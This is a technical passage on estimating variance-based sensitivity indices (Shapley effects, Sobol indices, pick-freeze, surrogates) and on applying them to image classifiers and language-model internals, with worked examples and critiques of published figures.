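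For one case x, the usual local Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction among the features. With conditional masking, their average over the population is zero for every feature, because positive and negative values cancel. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, avoid this cancellation by assigning each group S the value (F_S(x) − E[F(X)])² and computing Shapley values from these squares. The average of the squares over all cases is ν(S), so by the additivity axiom the average of the resulting local values is the Shapley effect. Borgonovo and colleagues state this result in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* for any model with finite variance, whether or not the features are independent.

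Squaring the usual local values, which already divide each component among its features, gives a different answer from dividing the variance. For independent features, a local value contains 1/|S| of each component f_S, so its variance contains 1/|S|² of the component's variance, while the Shapley effect contains 1/|S|. In the three-feature model, the local values of feature 1 have a variance of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 1.36, compared with a Shapley effect of 1.83. The variances of all three features' local values sum to 3.83 instead of 5, because this calculation undercounts interactions. Borgonovo and colleagues prove a related formula for independent features that recovers the Shapley effect from local changes in the output. It divides each interaction by the square root of |S|, so squaring gives the fraction 1/|S|.

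The local values divide the squared deviation of a prediction from the mean among the features, and they can be negative, although their averages cannot. For 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5, the prediction at x1 = 1 and x2 = −2 is 0, which is also the mean. The expected prediction is 2.5 given feature 1 alone and −4 given feature 2 alone, so the squared deviations are 6.25 and 16, and the squared deviation given both features is 0. The local values are −4.875 for feature 1 and 4.875 for feature 2. Feature 1 has a negative value because, on average over the two orders, learning it moves the expected prediction closer to the mean. Over the whole population, the local values of feature 1 average 4.625.

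Borgonovo and colleagues suggest plotting the squared local values before averaging them, because the plot can show that a feature matters only in one region of the data. In their insurance example, the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the whole portfolio.

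## Estimating the indices from a model and data

The worked examples so far have exact answers because their formulas and distributions are simple. With a trained model, an analyst has only some data and the ability to run the model on chosen rows, so they have to estimate every index. Some estimators are wrong on average, however many rows they use.

### Swapping columns between two samples

For independent features, the standard method is called pick-freeze:

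1. Draw two separate samples of n rows each, A and B.
2. For each feature i, copy A but take column i from B.
3. Run the model on A, on B and on the d mixed tables, which takes (d + 2)n calls.

A row of B and the matching row of mixed table i share only feature i. Once that feature is fixed, the model's outputs on the two rows are independent and have the same average, F_i. Their covariance is therefore Var(F_i), the closed index of feature i.

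A row of A and the matching mixed row differ only in feature i. With the other features fixed, their outputs are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the variance of that distribution is half the expected squared difference between the draws. Jansen's estimator, published in 1999, therefore averages half the squared differences over all rows to get the total index.

Suppose F = 2x1 + x2 with independent standard normal features, A contains the row (1, 2), and B contains the row (−1, 0). The mixed row for feature 1 is (−1, 2). The outputs are 4 for the row from A, −2 for the row from B and 0 for the mixed row, so these rows contribute (−2)(0) = 0 to the average product and (4 − 0)²/2 = 8 to Jansen's average. Over many rows, both averages approach 4.

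*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) reports that estimating closed indices takes 2n model calls for one group of features and (K + 1)n for K groups, where n is the number of rows per sample. With ten features and 1,000 rows per sample, the closed and total indices of all single features take 12,000 calls, and the closed indices of all groups take about a million.

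The two estimators differ in precision. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends Jansen's for total indices, partly because it is never negative and gives zero when the true index is zero. The covariance estimator has neither property, and its error stays large when the index is small. In the example, feature 2's closed and total indices are both 1. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.16 for the closed index and 0.045 for the total index. The estimated closed index will exceed the estimated total index in about half of all runs.

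Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, describe Owen's 2013 method for estimating small indices more precisely. The method subtracts from each of the two outputs the output of a row in which the features under study have new values, then averages the product of the two differences. This takes four calls per row instead of two. With 10,000 calls, it lowers the standard error for feature 2 from 0.07 to 0.04 but raises it for feature 1 from 0.09 to 0.18.

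### What goes wrong with correlated features

If the features are correlated, swapping columns can produce impossible rows, such as evening deliveries to the centre after the van ban.

If the two features of 2x1 + x2 have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance estimator converges to 5 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. These values are the covariances of the whole output with each feature's marginal prediction, which in an additive model are the covariance shares. By comparison, the subset variances are 4 and 1 under marginal masking and 6.25 and 4 under conditional masking. Jansen's estimator converges to 4 for feature 1, so the "closed" index of 5 exceeds the "total" index of 4 even with unlimited data.

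Analysts also cannot use pick-freeze when they have a file of past predictions but cannot run the model, because the file has no outputs for the mixed rows.

### Averaging over replacement rows

Marginal masking allows mixed rows but requires an average over them. For K data rows and N replacement draws per row, the estimates are

F̂_S(x_i) = (1/N) Σ_j F(x_{i,S}, z_ij) and ν̂(S) = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_i (F̂_S(x_i) − average of F̂_S)²,

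where z_ij holds the masked features of a randomly drawn data row. This takes K · N calls for each group S.

With fresh draws for every row, the estimate is too high on average. Each F̂_S(x_i) equals the true masked prediction plus an error with mean zero. The variance of that error is the variance of the output over the replacement draws, divided by N. The errors of different rows are independent, so their variance adds to the variance of the true predictions:

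E[ν̂(S)] = ν(S) + L(S)/N,

where L(S) is the leftover variance, meaning the variance over the draws averaged over the data rows. Zhang and Chen prove this for independent features, where L(S) is Var(F) − ν(S). More data rows do not help, because K does not appear in the extra term.

The bias is largest for the features that matter least. For feature 2 of 2x1 + x2, the leftover variance comes from 2x1 and equals 4. With ten draws, the expected estimate rises by a tenth of this variance, from 1 to 1.4. For feature 1, the leftover variance is 1, so the expected estimate rises only from 4 to 4.1. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, a third feature that the model ignores would have an expected estimate of 7/10 = 0.7 instead of 0.

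This bias also distorts interactions. The variance with no feature masked needs no replacement draws and so lacks the bias, which means the joint Möbius term includes the errors of both features with a minus sign. If the features are independent, the expected term is 5 − 4.1 − 1.4 = −0.5 instead of the true value of 0, which an analyst could mistake for redundancy. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 draws for the Californian house prices, which would limit the bias to about 0.2% of the variance of the predictions for mixed rows, so it is unlikely to explain their negative term for latitude and longitude.

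The correction takes the sample variance of each data row's N outputs, divides it by N, and subtracts the average of these values from ν̂(S). The corrected estimate is unbiased for any N of at least 2. With two draws per row, it is essentially the pick-freeze covariance.

Without a correction, the analyst has to divide a fixed number of calls between data rows and draws. Zhang and Chen show that the best number of draws per row grows with the cube root of the number of calls and is larger for small indices. With 10,000 calls and independent features, their formula gives about 54 draws per row over 184 rows for feature 2, and 8 or 9 draws per row over about 1,200 rows for feature 1. Even with the best split, the typical error for feature 2 is about 0.13, compared with 0.07 for pick-freeze with the same number of calls.

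Many programs use the same N replacement rows for every data row, which changes the error. In an additive model, the replacement rows then shift all masked predictions by the same amount, which does not affect their variance. The estimate for feature 2 is therefore 1 on average, even with ten draws. Subtracting the correction for fresh draws would wrongly lower it to 0.6.

Interactions still cause a bias with shared draws. For F = x1x2 with independent standard normal features, the estimated masked prediction for feature 1 is x1 times the average of the N replacement values of x2. Its variance is the square of that average, which has an expected value of 1/N, while the true variance is 0. Fresh draws give the same expected error, and the actual error approaches 1/N as the number of data rows grows. With shared draws, the error still depends on which replacement rows were drawn, even with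 many data rows.

The right correction for shared draws comes from the original analysis of variance. The outputs form a table with a row for each case and a column for each replacement, like the potato yields for each fertiliser and variety. One computes the interaction in each cell, sums the squares, divides by (K − 1)(N − 1) and then by N, and subtracts the result from ν̂(S).

### Drawing from the conditional distribution

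Conditional masking uses the same averages but needs replacement values from a conditional distribution, which an analyst rarely knows for every group. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* points out that this problem arises even when complete rows are easy to generate. For example, a simulation might first draw the parameters of a storm and then the resulting load on a structure. Fixing the load and redrawing the parameters reverses that order, and there may be no direct way to do it.

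An analyst can compute Shapley effects from total indices instead of subset variances, which gives the same effects and avoids the bias from having few draws. Under conditional masking, a total index is an average of variances within groups of similar cases, and a sample variance is unbiased even with two draws. Iooss and Prieur describe a version that goes through random orders of the features, using one outer draw and three inner draws at each step. The individual indices it produces are far too noisy to use, but the noise averages out in the Shapley effects.

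The main differences between the samplers lie in what they assume about the features:

| Sampler | Where the replacement values come from | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | A normal distribution with the means and covariances of the data | Dependence is not linear |
| Nearest-neighbour | Observed rows with similar values of the kept features | The group has many features, so no row is close |
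| Tree-based | Observed rows in the same final region of a tree that splits on the kept features | Regions are so wide that the features remain dependent inside them |
| Learned | A generative model, such as a normalizing flow or a diffusion model | There are too few data to train it, or its errors go unnoticed |

A Gaussian sampler needs only the covariance matrix and is exact for normal features, but it can give wrong Shapley effects for other features. Suppose x1 is standard normal, x2 = (x1² − 1)/√2 and F = x1 + x2. The two features are uncorrelated, so the sampler treats them as independent and gives each a Shapley effect of 1. The correct effects are 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, because x1 determines x2.

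A tree approximates such a curve in steps. For 2x1 + x2 at a correlation of 0.5, a tree with a single split at x1 = 0 gives feature 1 a subset variance of 5.43. This is between the marginal value of 4 and the conditional value of 6.25, and further splits bring it closer to 6.25.

To see how an error in the sampler moves variance between features, suppose that the true correlation is 0.5 but the analyst uses a Gaussian sampler with a different value:

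| Correlation in the sampler | ν({1}) | ν({2}) | Joint Möbius term | Shapley effects | Total index of feature 1, by difference | Total index of feature 1, by redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 5.29 | 2.56 | −0.85 | 4.87 and 2.13 | 4.44 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 6.25 | 4 | −3.25 | 4.63 and 2.37 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7.84 | 6.76 | −7.6 | 4.04 and 2.96 | 0.24 | 2.4 |

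The Shapley effects always sum to 7, so checking their sum cannot detect a wrong sampler. In the last row, feature 1 alone appears to explain more than the whole output variance, which is impossible under true conditional masking. Comparing the last two columns is a more sensitive check, because the two formulas for the total index agree under the correct conditional distribution. A gap larger than the sampling error shows that the sampler is wrong.

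If the analyst knows the joint distribution, Markov chain Monte Carlo can replace an approximate sampler. It changes the masked features in small random steps that preserve the right conditional distribution. A chain of finite length still depends on where it started, which biases the estimate. *Coupled unbiased MCMC* removes this bias by running a second chain one step behind the first, with shared random numbers, until the two meet. The sum of the differences between the chains corrects the estimate. Sharing random numbers between successive groups of features also makes the differences between their estimates, and hence the estimated Shapley effects, less noisy.

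### Neighbours in a single data set

With a fixed data set, the simplest substitute for a mixed row is another observed row. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) studies a single-feature version of this method, which sorts the rows by the feature's value and pairs each row with the next. The same sample can be used for every feature, whereas pick-freeze needs a new set of model runs for each.

In *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026) extend this to groups of features. They connect each row to its K nearest neighbours in the group's features and multiply the outputs of connected rows. The average of these products, minus the average product over all pairs of different rows, estimates the conditional subset variance. Dividing this estimate by the output variance gives the share. The method is pick-freeze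 with a neighbour in place of the mixed row. It needs no model calls, and for a fixed K the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of rows.

The method's weakness is that neighbours are not identical. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a bound on the error that, apart from logarithmic factors, shrinks with the number of rows n like 1/√n for groups of one or two features, but only like n^(−1/d) for groups of d ≥ 3. Halving that bound for a group of ten features requires about a thousand times as many rows. The method also assumes that no two distances are tied, which excludes purely categorical features, and its choice of neighbours depends on the features' units.

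Imperfect matching usually makes the estimate of explained variance too low, because cases with different expected outputs have less similar outputs than true matches would. This can make total indices too high. If the estimate for nine of ten features is too low, the tenth appears to add something, even if the model ignores it.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method mainly for choosing features, adding at each step the one that most increases the estimated explained variance. Their simulations had 300 cases and 25 independent normal features, three of which affected the mean outcome. When the outcome was sin(x1) + cos(x2)x3 plus noise, the method chose exactly those three in 76% of runs, compared with 51% for the best competitor. When the size of the noise also depended on two other features, the method's rate fell to 32%, compared with 10% for the best competitor.

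For x1x2 + x1x3 plus noise, they report 99%. This is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as they describe it. No single feature changes the mean outcome in that model, so the first choice should be mostly random, and the algorithm never removes a feature once it is chosen.

They also added 514 artificial features, 500 of them pure noise, to the eight in the California housing data. Using 2,000 rows and ten neighbours, the method chose median income, longitude, latitude and average occupancy. An XGBoost model trained on these four had a mean squared error of 0.225, compared with 0.204 for a model trained on all eight real features. This is good evidence that the method can find a small set of useful features, but it does not test the accuracy of the indices.

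### Thirty correlated inputs

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* avoids neighbours by estimating densities. Its output is a yes-or-no event, such as the failure of a structure, with a small probability p. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure given x_S is p times the ratio of two densities of x_S, one among failures and one among all cases. The subset variance of S, as a share of the output variance, is therefore

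(p/(1 − p)) · (average of this ratio over the failures − 1).

The analyst knows the density among all cases but has to estimate the density among failures from a sample of them. The analyst fits this density on half of the sample and computes the average on the other half. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion groups of inputs, but 100 random orders of the inputs require at most 2,900 of these groups.

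The first test used a linear model with 30 correlated normal inputs, a failure probability of about 0.001 and 5,000 failures. A mixture of five normal distributions gave the most precise effects and took 1 hour 26 minutes on a desktop computer. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every data point, took 56 minutes but produced very wide error intervals. A normalizing flow took 26 hours and still had trouble with the largest effects. The test favours the mixture because the inputs are themselves normal.

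The second test simulates the spread of a forest fire with ten inputs, two of which, wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel, have a correlation of −0.8. With 5,400 failures and 200 orders, the three density estimators gave results that agreed with each other but not with the reference values. The paper suggests that all three made a similar mistake because the input densities are complex, or that the sample of orders was unsuitable. Since estimators can share a mistake, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The paper's error intervals cannot reveal a shared mistake, because they measure how much an estimate varies around its own average, not how far that average is from the true value.

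### Indices from the coefficients of a surrogate

If each run of a model takes hours, an analyst can fit a faster approximation, called a surrogate, to a few hundred runs and analyse that instead. With some surrogates, the analyst can compute the indices directly from the coefficients, as with the basis-fitting methods for hierarchical components.

Polynomial chaos expansion represents the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1. The variance of this surrogate is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term. For independent features, the closed index of feature i is the sum of the squared coefficients of the polynomials in x_i alone, and its total index is the same sum over all polynomials that contain x_i.

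For example, suppose the model is x1x2² and the features are independent standard normal variables. The model can be written as x1 + √2 · x1 · (x2² − 1)/√2. The coefficients are 1 and √2, so the main effect of feature 1 has variance 1 and the interaction has variance 2. The interaction polynomial has degree 3, so if the analyst keeps only polynomials up to degree 2, the surrogate is x1 and feature 1 appears to explain all the variance. But feature 1 explains only a third of the variance on its own, and feature 2 has a total index of two thirds.

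Higher degrees require many more polynomials. With ten features, there are 286 up to degree 3 and 3,003 up to degree 5. Higher degrees also help little when the output jumps. *A tree-based Polynomial Chaos expansion for surrogate modeling and sensitivity analysis* (Ben Said, Alfonsi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a function that steps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint of a uniform feature. A straight line captures 75% of its variance and a polynomial of degree 5 only 90%, and oscillations near the step remain even at high degrees. The paper therefore splits the input space as a regression tree does and fits a separate polynomial in each part. Tree ensembles pose the same problem because their predictions change only in jumps.

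Another option is to fit an additive Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and conditioning it on the data gives a fitted curve with error bands. In *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) write the function as a sum of main effects and interactions and constrain each component to average zero over each of its features. For independent features, this gives the functional ANOVA components, and the variance of each fitted component has a closed-form expression.

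Without the constraint, the fit does not uniquely determine the components. Lu and colleagues fitted data generated from x1² − 2x2 + cos(3x1)sin(5x2), using nine starting points. The unconstrained version reached three different solutions and put parts of the main effects into the interaction, while the constrained version reached the same solution every time. On a robotics data set with eight features, two main effects and one interaction explained over 99% of the variance, whereas an earlier additive model had needed an eight-way interaction. The constraint assumes the features are independent, so when they are correlated, the components are not orthogonal in the real population.

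Surrogates can greatly reduce the number of model runs needed. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, studied a formula for the strength of metals with ten inputs. A spline surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs matched the indices that a Fourier-based method obtained from two million. Pick-freeze with about 1,000 runs had large errors, and the surrogate remained the most accurate method up to tens of thousands of runs. A trained prediction model can often process that many rows in seconds, so a surrogate usually saves less time in machine learning.

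A surrogate that fits fairly well can still give poor indices. Under conditional masking, or with independent features, the standard deviation of F_S can differ between model and surrogate by up to the surrogate's root mean squared error. If the surrogate fails to explain 4% of the output's variance, this error is 0.2 of the output's standard deviation. A feature that explains 25% of the variance (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same scale) could then appear to explain anything from 9% to 49%. These are worst cases, in which the whole error falls on one feature, but running the surrogate more often does not reduce the error.

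### A first-order index above its total index

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) shows how an estimation error can be mistaken for an effect of correlation. The index scores how efficiently 39 organisations use paid language models, based on three metrics: how often requests reuse stored text (the cache hit rate), the number of times stored text is read per write (the cache amortization ratio), and the share of usage that goes to expensive models. It compares each organisation with 500 random groups of 15 peers, using the weights that favour that organisation most in each comparison, and averages the results.

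For the amortization ratio, Wong and colleagues report a first-order index (the closed index of a single feature) of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. When inputs are independent, the total index includes everything in the first-order index, so it cannot be smaller. They attribute the reversal to the ratio's correlation of −0.30 with the cache hit rate. But they also state that the estimator samples each metric separately from its own distribution, which makes the sampled metrics independent, whatever their correlation among the 39 organisations. The reversal must therefore come from an error in the estimates, due either to chance or to a mistake in the calculation.

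Correlation would be a poor explanation even if the samples had preserved it. Pick-freeze on correlated rows can reverse the order of the indices, as 2x1 + x2 showed, but the correlation there was positive. Here the metrics are scaled so that higher is better and the score rises with each one, so in an additive approximation a negative correlation lowers the first-order estimate. It leaves Jansen's total index unchanged. The ratio also has a correlation of 0.08 with the third metric, but this is too weak to offset the effect unless the third metric affects the score nearly four times as much as the cache hit rate does. The third metric's total index is only 0.26, against 0.41 for the cache hit rate.

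The other figures suggest that the error is in the first-order index. If the amortization ratio alone explained 69% of the variance, at most 31% would be left for all effects involving the cache hit rate, but its total index is 0.41. The three total indices are consistent with each other. They sum to 1.15, and since this sum counts each interaction at least twice, interactions can account for at most 15% of the variance. If the totals are right, the first-order index of the amortization ratio is between 0.33 and 0.48.

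Chance could produce such a gap. In an additive model with normal features, where both indices are truly 0.48, a difference of 0.21 is two standard errors with about 110 rows per sample. The paper does not state its sample size. Matching that precision for the score probably takes more rows, because a few low scores account for most of its variance. The score has a ceiling of 100, and 36 of the 39 organisations are above 90. The random choice of peers is a less likely cause of the gap. If the choice differed between calls, it would on average raise Jansen's total index and leave the covariance unchanged.

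Wong and colleagues rightly advise reading the indices as approximate, but the remedy for the gap depends on its cause. If chance caused it, larger samples will close it. A mistake in the code would show up in the indices for their simpler score, which weights the three metrics equally. That score is additive, so with independent sampling each first-order index must equal the corresponding total index, and both can be calculated exactly from the metrics' variances.

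## Applying the decomposition to images, language models and predictions over time

An image has thousands of correlated pixels, and a language model's internal states contain even more values, so nobody can estimate their joint distribution. Researchers who apply variance decomposition to such models usually define a few random inputs themselves. For example, they keep one photograph fixed and hide parts of it at random, so the variance comes from the hiding and not from differences between photographs.

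### Random masks instead of random features

Suppose an image classifier gives a cat score of 1 if at least one of the cat's eyes is visible and 0 otherwise. In real photographs, the pixels of the two eyes are strongly correlated. But if the analyst takes one photograph and tosses a separate coin to decide whether to hide each eye, the score depends on two independent inputs. The components are then orthogonal again, their variances add up to the total variance, and marginal and conditional masking agree.

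The score is 0 only when both eyes are hidden, so its variance is 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16. Each eye alone explains a third of this variance and their interaction explains the remaining third, so each eye has a total index of two thirds. Occlusion, a simpler method, would hide one eye at a time. This would never change the score, so both eyes would get zero importance.

If the analyst instead hides each eye only 5% of the time, each eye alone explains about 5% of the variance and the interaction about 90%, although the classifier and the photograph are the same. Independent masks remove the covariance terms, but they make the shares depend on how the analyst samples the masks. They can still produce unrealistic inputs, since a photograph with half its area blacked out is as artificial as a row with an impossible combination of features.

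### Sobol attribution for images

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, turned this idea into a method for explaining one prediction of an image classifier:

1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid and give each of the 121 regions a random mask value M between 0 and 1.
2. Fade each region towards a fixed colour μ, such as black, by replacing each pixel value x with xM + μ(1 − M). This is a gradual form of baseline masking.
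3. Run the classifier on two sets of 32 masked images, and on 121 further sets that each take one region's mask values from the second set and the rest from the first. This takes 32 · (121 + 2) = 3,936 calls.
4. Compute each region's total index with Jansen's estimator and display the results as a heat map.

The mask values come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than ordinary random draws.

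The variance is over masks of a single image, so the map shows which regions of that image affect the score when they fade. Few of the masked images are close to the original, because 121 independent mask values are almost never all near 1. The map therefore describes the classifier's behaviour on images whose regions are typically half faded.

The result can depend on the fading step, or fill-in operator. If the score is a weighted sum of the regions' brightness, a region with weight w and brightness x contributes a variance of w²(x − μ)²/12, where μ is the brightness of the fill-in. With a black fill-in, a black region gets a total index of zero, however large its weight, because fading it changes nothing. With a white fill-in, the same region could rank first. Fel and colleagues also allow blurring as a fill-in, which has a similar problem with regions of uniform colour.

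The tests of Sobol attribution used image classifiers that were standard at the time. In the "pointing game", a method scores a hit if the pixel it ranks as most important lies inside a box that people drew around the object. On the Pascal VOC photographs with the VGG16 network, Sobol attribution hit 87.7% of the time. RISE, the leading method that also needed only the classifier's outputs, hit 86.9%, and always choosing the centre of the image hit 69.6%. Sobol attribution took 6.4 seconds per image, about half of RISE's 13.2.

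The deletion test greys out pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's score falls, so lower values are better. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with the ResNet50V2 network, total indices scored 0.121, RISE 0.127 and random deletion 0.235. First-order indices did worse than total indices, at 0.170, which suggests that interactions between regions matter. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.123 here but did better than Sobol attribution on the other three networks. When Fel and colleagues halved the number of calls to the network, the score for total indices rose only slightly, to 0.123.

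Fading a word makes little sense, so for text they removed words whose mask value was below 0.5. On film reviews with the language model BERT, a word deletion test gave 0.662 for total indices and 0.531 for removing one word at a time. They attributed the worse score for total indices to removing half the words on average, which often deleted the ones that supported the decision. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, which removed only about one word in twenty, improved the score to 0.527. The mask distribution therefore mattered more than the choice between Sobol attribution and the best gradient-based method, whose scores had differed by only 0.02.

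A total index also does not show whether a region raises or lowers the score. A signed variant multiplies the index by the sign of the change in the score when that region alone is hidden. The signed variant improved results in most of the pointing tests, where photographs often contain several objects, but made the deletion scores worse.

Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), presents the method again and warns that tests of this kind also need a baseline, and may favour methods that use the same one. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour, much as the fill-in does. The thesis also reports that heat maps of this kind helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. A later paper, *Making Sense of Dependence*, measures the statistical dependence between regions and the output instead of variance,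 and reports producing equally faithful maps up to eight times faster.

### Brightness, rotation and tilt

An engineer may care more about whether a classifier still works when the lighting changes than about which parts of an image it relies on. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) keep one image fixed and vary a few physical conditions. With so few inputs, they can fit a polynomial surrogate and compute every sensitivity index from its coefficients.

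Their first classifier sorts photographs of weld seams into six classes, including good welds and burn-through. They generated 1,000 versions of one photograph, with brightness between 0 and 2 times the original, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and tilt of up to 20 degrees. They then fitted polynomials of up to degree 4.

| Input | Variance explained alone | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 17.1% | 42.4% |
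| Rotation | 11.0% | 29.7% |
| Tilt | 37.0% | 68.9% |

In the paper, the total indices follow from the interactions, the largest of which is between brightness and tilt, at 16.2%. The paper's text gives brightness and rotation an influence of 0.03 each, but its table shows that 0.03 is the index of their interaction. An engineer who relied on the text would wrongly conclude that lighting hardly matters.

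The second classifier checks the brand emblems on cars in BMW factories. The researchers took 100 photographs under different lighting and at different angles instead of using artificial images. Brightness alone explained 22.9% of the variance, rotation alone 36.8% and their interaction 40.3%. Testing each condition separately would therefore miss the interaction.

These shares depend on the ranges. If the output were linear in tilt, doubling the range of tilt would quadruple the variance it contributes. The shares also depend on the scale of the output. Bahr and colleagues analyse the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability because polynomials, unlike probabilities, can take any value. On that scale, a change from 99% to 99.99% counts about as much as a change from 50% to 99%, although only the second is likely to affect a decision. The results describe how one image's log-odds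 respond to a chosen range of conditions. Conclusions about the factory would require testing many images under the conditions that occur there.

### Swapping the parts of a language model

The random inputs can also be values computed inside a model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word separately. Each part adds a vector to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next word.

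To find out what a part does, researchers often set its vector to zero and see how much the output changes. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compare this with a swap, which replaces the vector with the one that the same part produced for another prompt. They choose this donor from the ten prompts most similar in how strongly the model prefers the right answer and how much each layer contributes to that preference. The output Y is the score of the correct next word minus that of a wrong one, and the swap index is

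ST_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y)).

The zero index has the same form but uses the output after zeroing instead of Y_swap. Both interventions apply only at the last word of the prompt. The variance in the denominator is computed over the prompts of one task, such as recalling facts.

Guo and colleagues take a positive difference between the two indices as a sign that the part carries content, because the wrong content does more harm than no content. A negative difference means that the model depends on the part's vector, but less on what is specific to the prompt.

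A linear example shows what the difference measures. Suppose a part adds a constant k plus a varying amount with mean zero and variance C to Y. Swapping in an independent donor changes Y by one random draw of the varying amount minus another, so half the mean squared change is C. If the part is set to zero instead, half the mean squared change is (C + k²)/2. The difference is therefore (C − k²)/2, which is positive when C is greater than k². Guo and colleagues derive a similar result under more general assumptions.

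They tested the older GPT-2 small, which has 24 such parts, and the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 pairs of prompts per task. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small correctly ranks "Yahoo" first. Replacing the first layer's MLP vector with the one from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" to 95th place. The swap index ranked this MLP first of the 24 parts for factual recall, while three standard measures of importance ranked it 9th, 11th and 13th. Its swap index was 2.31 times its zero index, a difference of 0.103. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first layer's attention part ranked first instead.

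The role of each part of the model depends on the task. In a second task, the model has to work out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. The largest positive differences for this task were in the attention parts of later layers, and the first MLP had a negative difference.

Guo and colleagues tested what kind of content a part carries by choosing donors that shared either the fact's subject or its relation, such as "is owned by".

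| Part of GPT-2 small | Swap index, subject and relation differ | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first layer | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| Attention, tenth layer | 0.067 | 0.014 | Little change from 0.067 |

They conclude that the early MLP carries the relation and the later attention part carries the subject. The early MLP result has a simpler explanation. After a single round of attention, the vector at the last position probably depends mostly on the last word, such as "by" or "in", and prompts with the same relation often end in the same word.

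Two of the supporting arguments are weaker than they look. The researchers checked their result by replacing the vector with its average instead of zero, and the difference was again positive, at 0.067. But in the linear example, this replacement gives an index of C/2, against C for the swap, so the difference is positive for every part whose vector varies. In the linear model, the swap index can also be at most twice the zero index. The observed ratio for the first MLP is 2.31, so the model does not describe that MLP exactly, unless the excess is due to chance.

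The swap index is also only loosely related to a true Sobol index. Guo and colleagues bound the distance between their swap index and an ideal index in which the parts are independent and each one varies while all others stay fixed. In the experiment, however, the later parts respond to the swap. Holding the later layers' vectors at their original values removed 82% of the mean squared effect of swapping the first MLP. This shows that the later layers process the swapped content, but it also suggests that this MLP's ideal index is much smaller than the reported one.

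They discard any part with an index above 1, since a true total index cannot exceed 1. This removed 3 of 72 results for GPT-2 small. An index that passes this check can still be inaccurate. For the model 2x1 + x2, redrawing x1 independently gives an index of 4/1.4 = 2.9 when the correlation is −0.9, which the check would exclude. When the correlation is 0.5, the index is 4/7 = 0.57, which passes even though the conditional total index is 3/7 = 0.43.

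The best evidence that the swap index ranks parts usefully comes from removing parts. GPT-2 small retained 70.0% accuracy on factual recall with only the two parts ranked highest by the swap index kept and the other 22 set to zero, against 57.4% with the two parts ranked highest by the zero index. The swap index measures how strongly the output on one task reacts to a replaced vector, not the part's share of the output variance.

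### Decomposing a language model's internal representations

One can also decompose the vectors themselves instead of intervening on parts. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts in which an event runs from a date in month A to a date in month B, and lasts as long as the time from month C to a fourth month. The model has to supply the fourth month, D = C + B − A, with months counted modulo 12. The difference B − A never appears in the prompt, so the model has to infer it.

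The three months vary over all 12³ = 1,728 combinations, each used once, so they are exactly independent. After each layer, the researchers take the vector at the last word and split it into a mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. The formulas are those of the functional ANOVA, with vectors in place of numbers. The share of variance of a component is its mean squared length divided by the mean squared distance of the full vector from its mean. (The researchers set vectors to zero where two of the months coincide before computing these shares, so the shares need not add up to exactly 1.)

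This design separates the steps of the calculation. If a vector depended only on the answer D, averaging over any one of the three months would make every answer equally likely and leave only the mean, so all of the vector's variance would belong to the three-way interaction. If a vector depended only on B − A, all of its variance would belong to the interaction of A and B.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the share of the interaction between A and B peaks at layer 15 and starts to fall around layers 17 and 18. Around those layers, the share of the three-way interaction rises sharply, and its vectors become organised by the answer D. This suggests that the model first represents the difference between A and B and then combines it with C.

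A large or orderly component may not affect the answer, so Arora and colleagues tested this by removing components and letting the model continue. The unmodified model had the right month among its top three predictions 85.4% of the time. Removing the interaction of A and B lowered this rate most at layers 15 to 17, and removing the three-way interaction lowered it sharply after layer 17. Removing either of the other two pairwise interactions had little effect, although both were clearly organised by the differences between their months. Control experiments suggest that this pattern can arise simply because two months appear in the same prompt.

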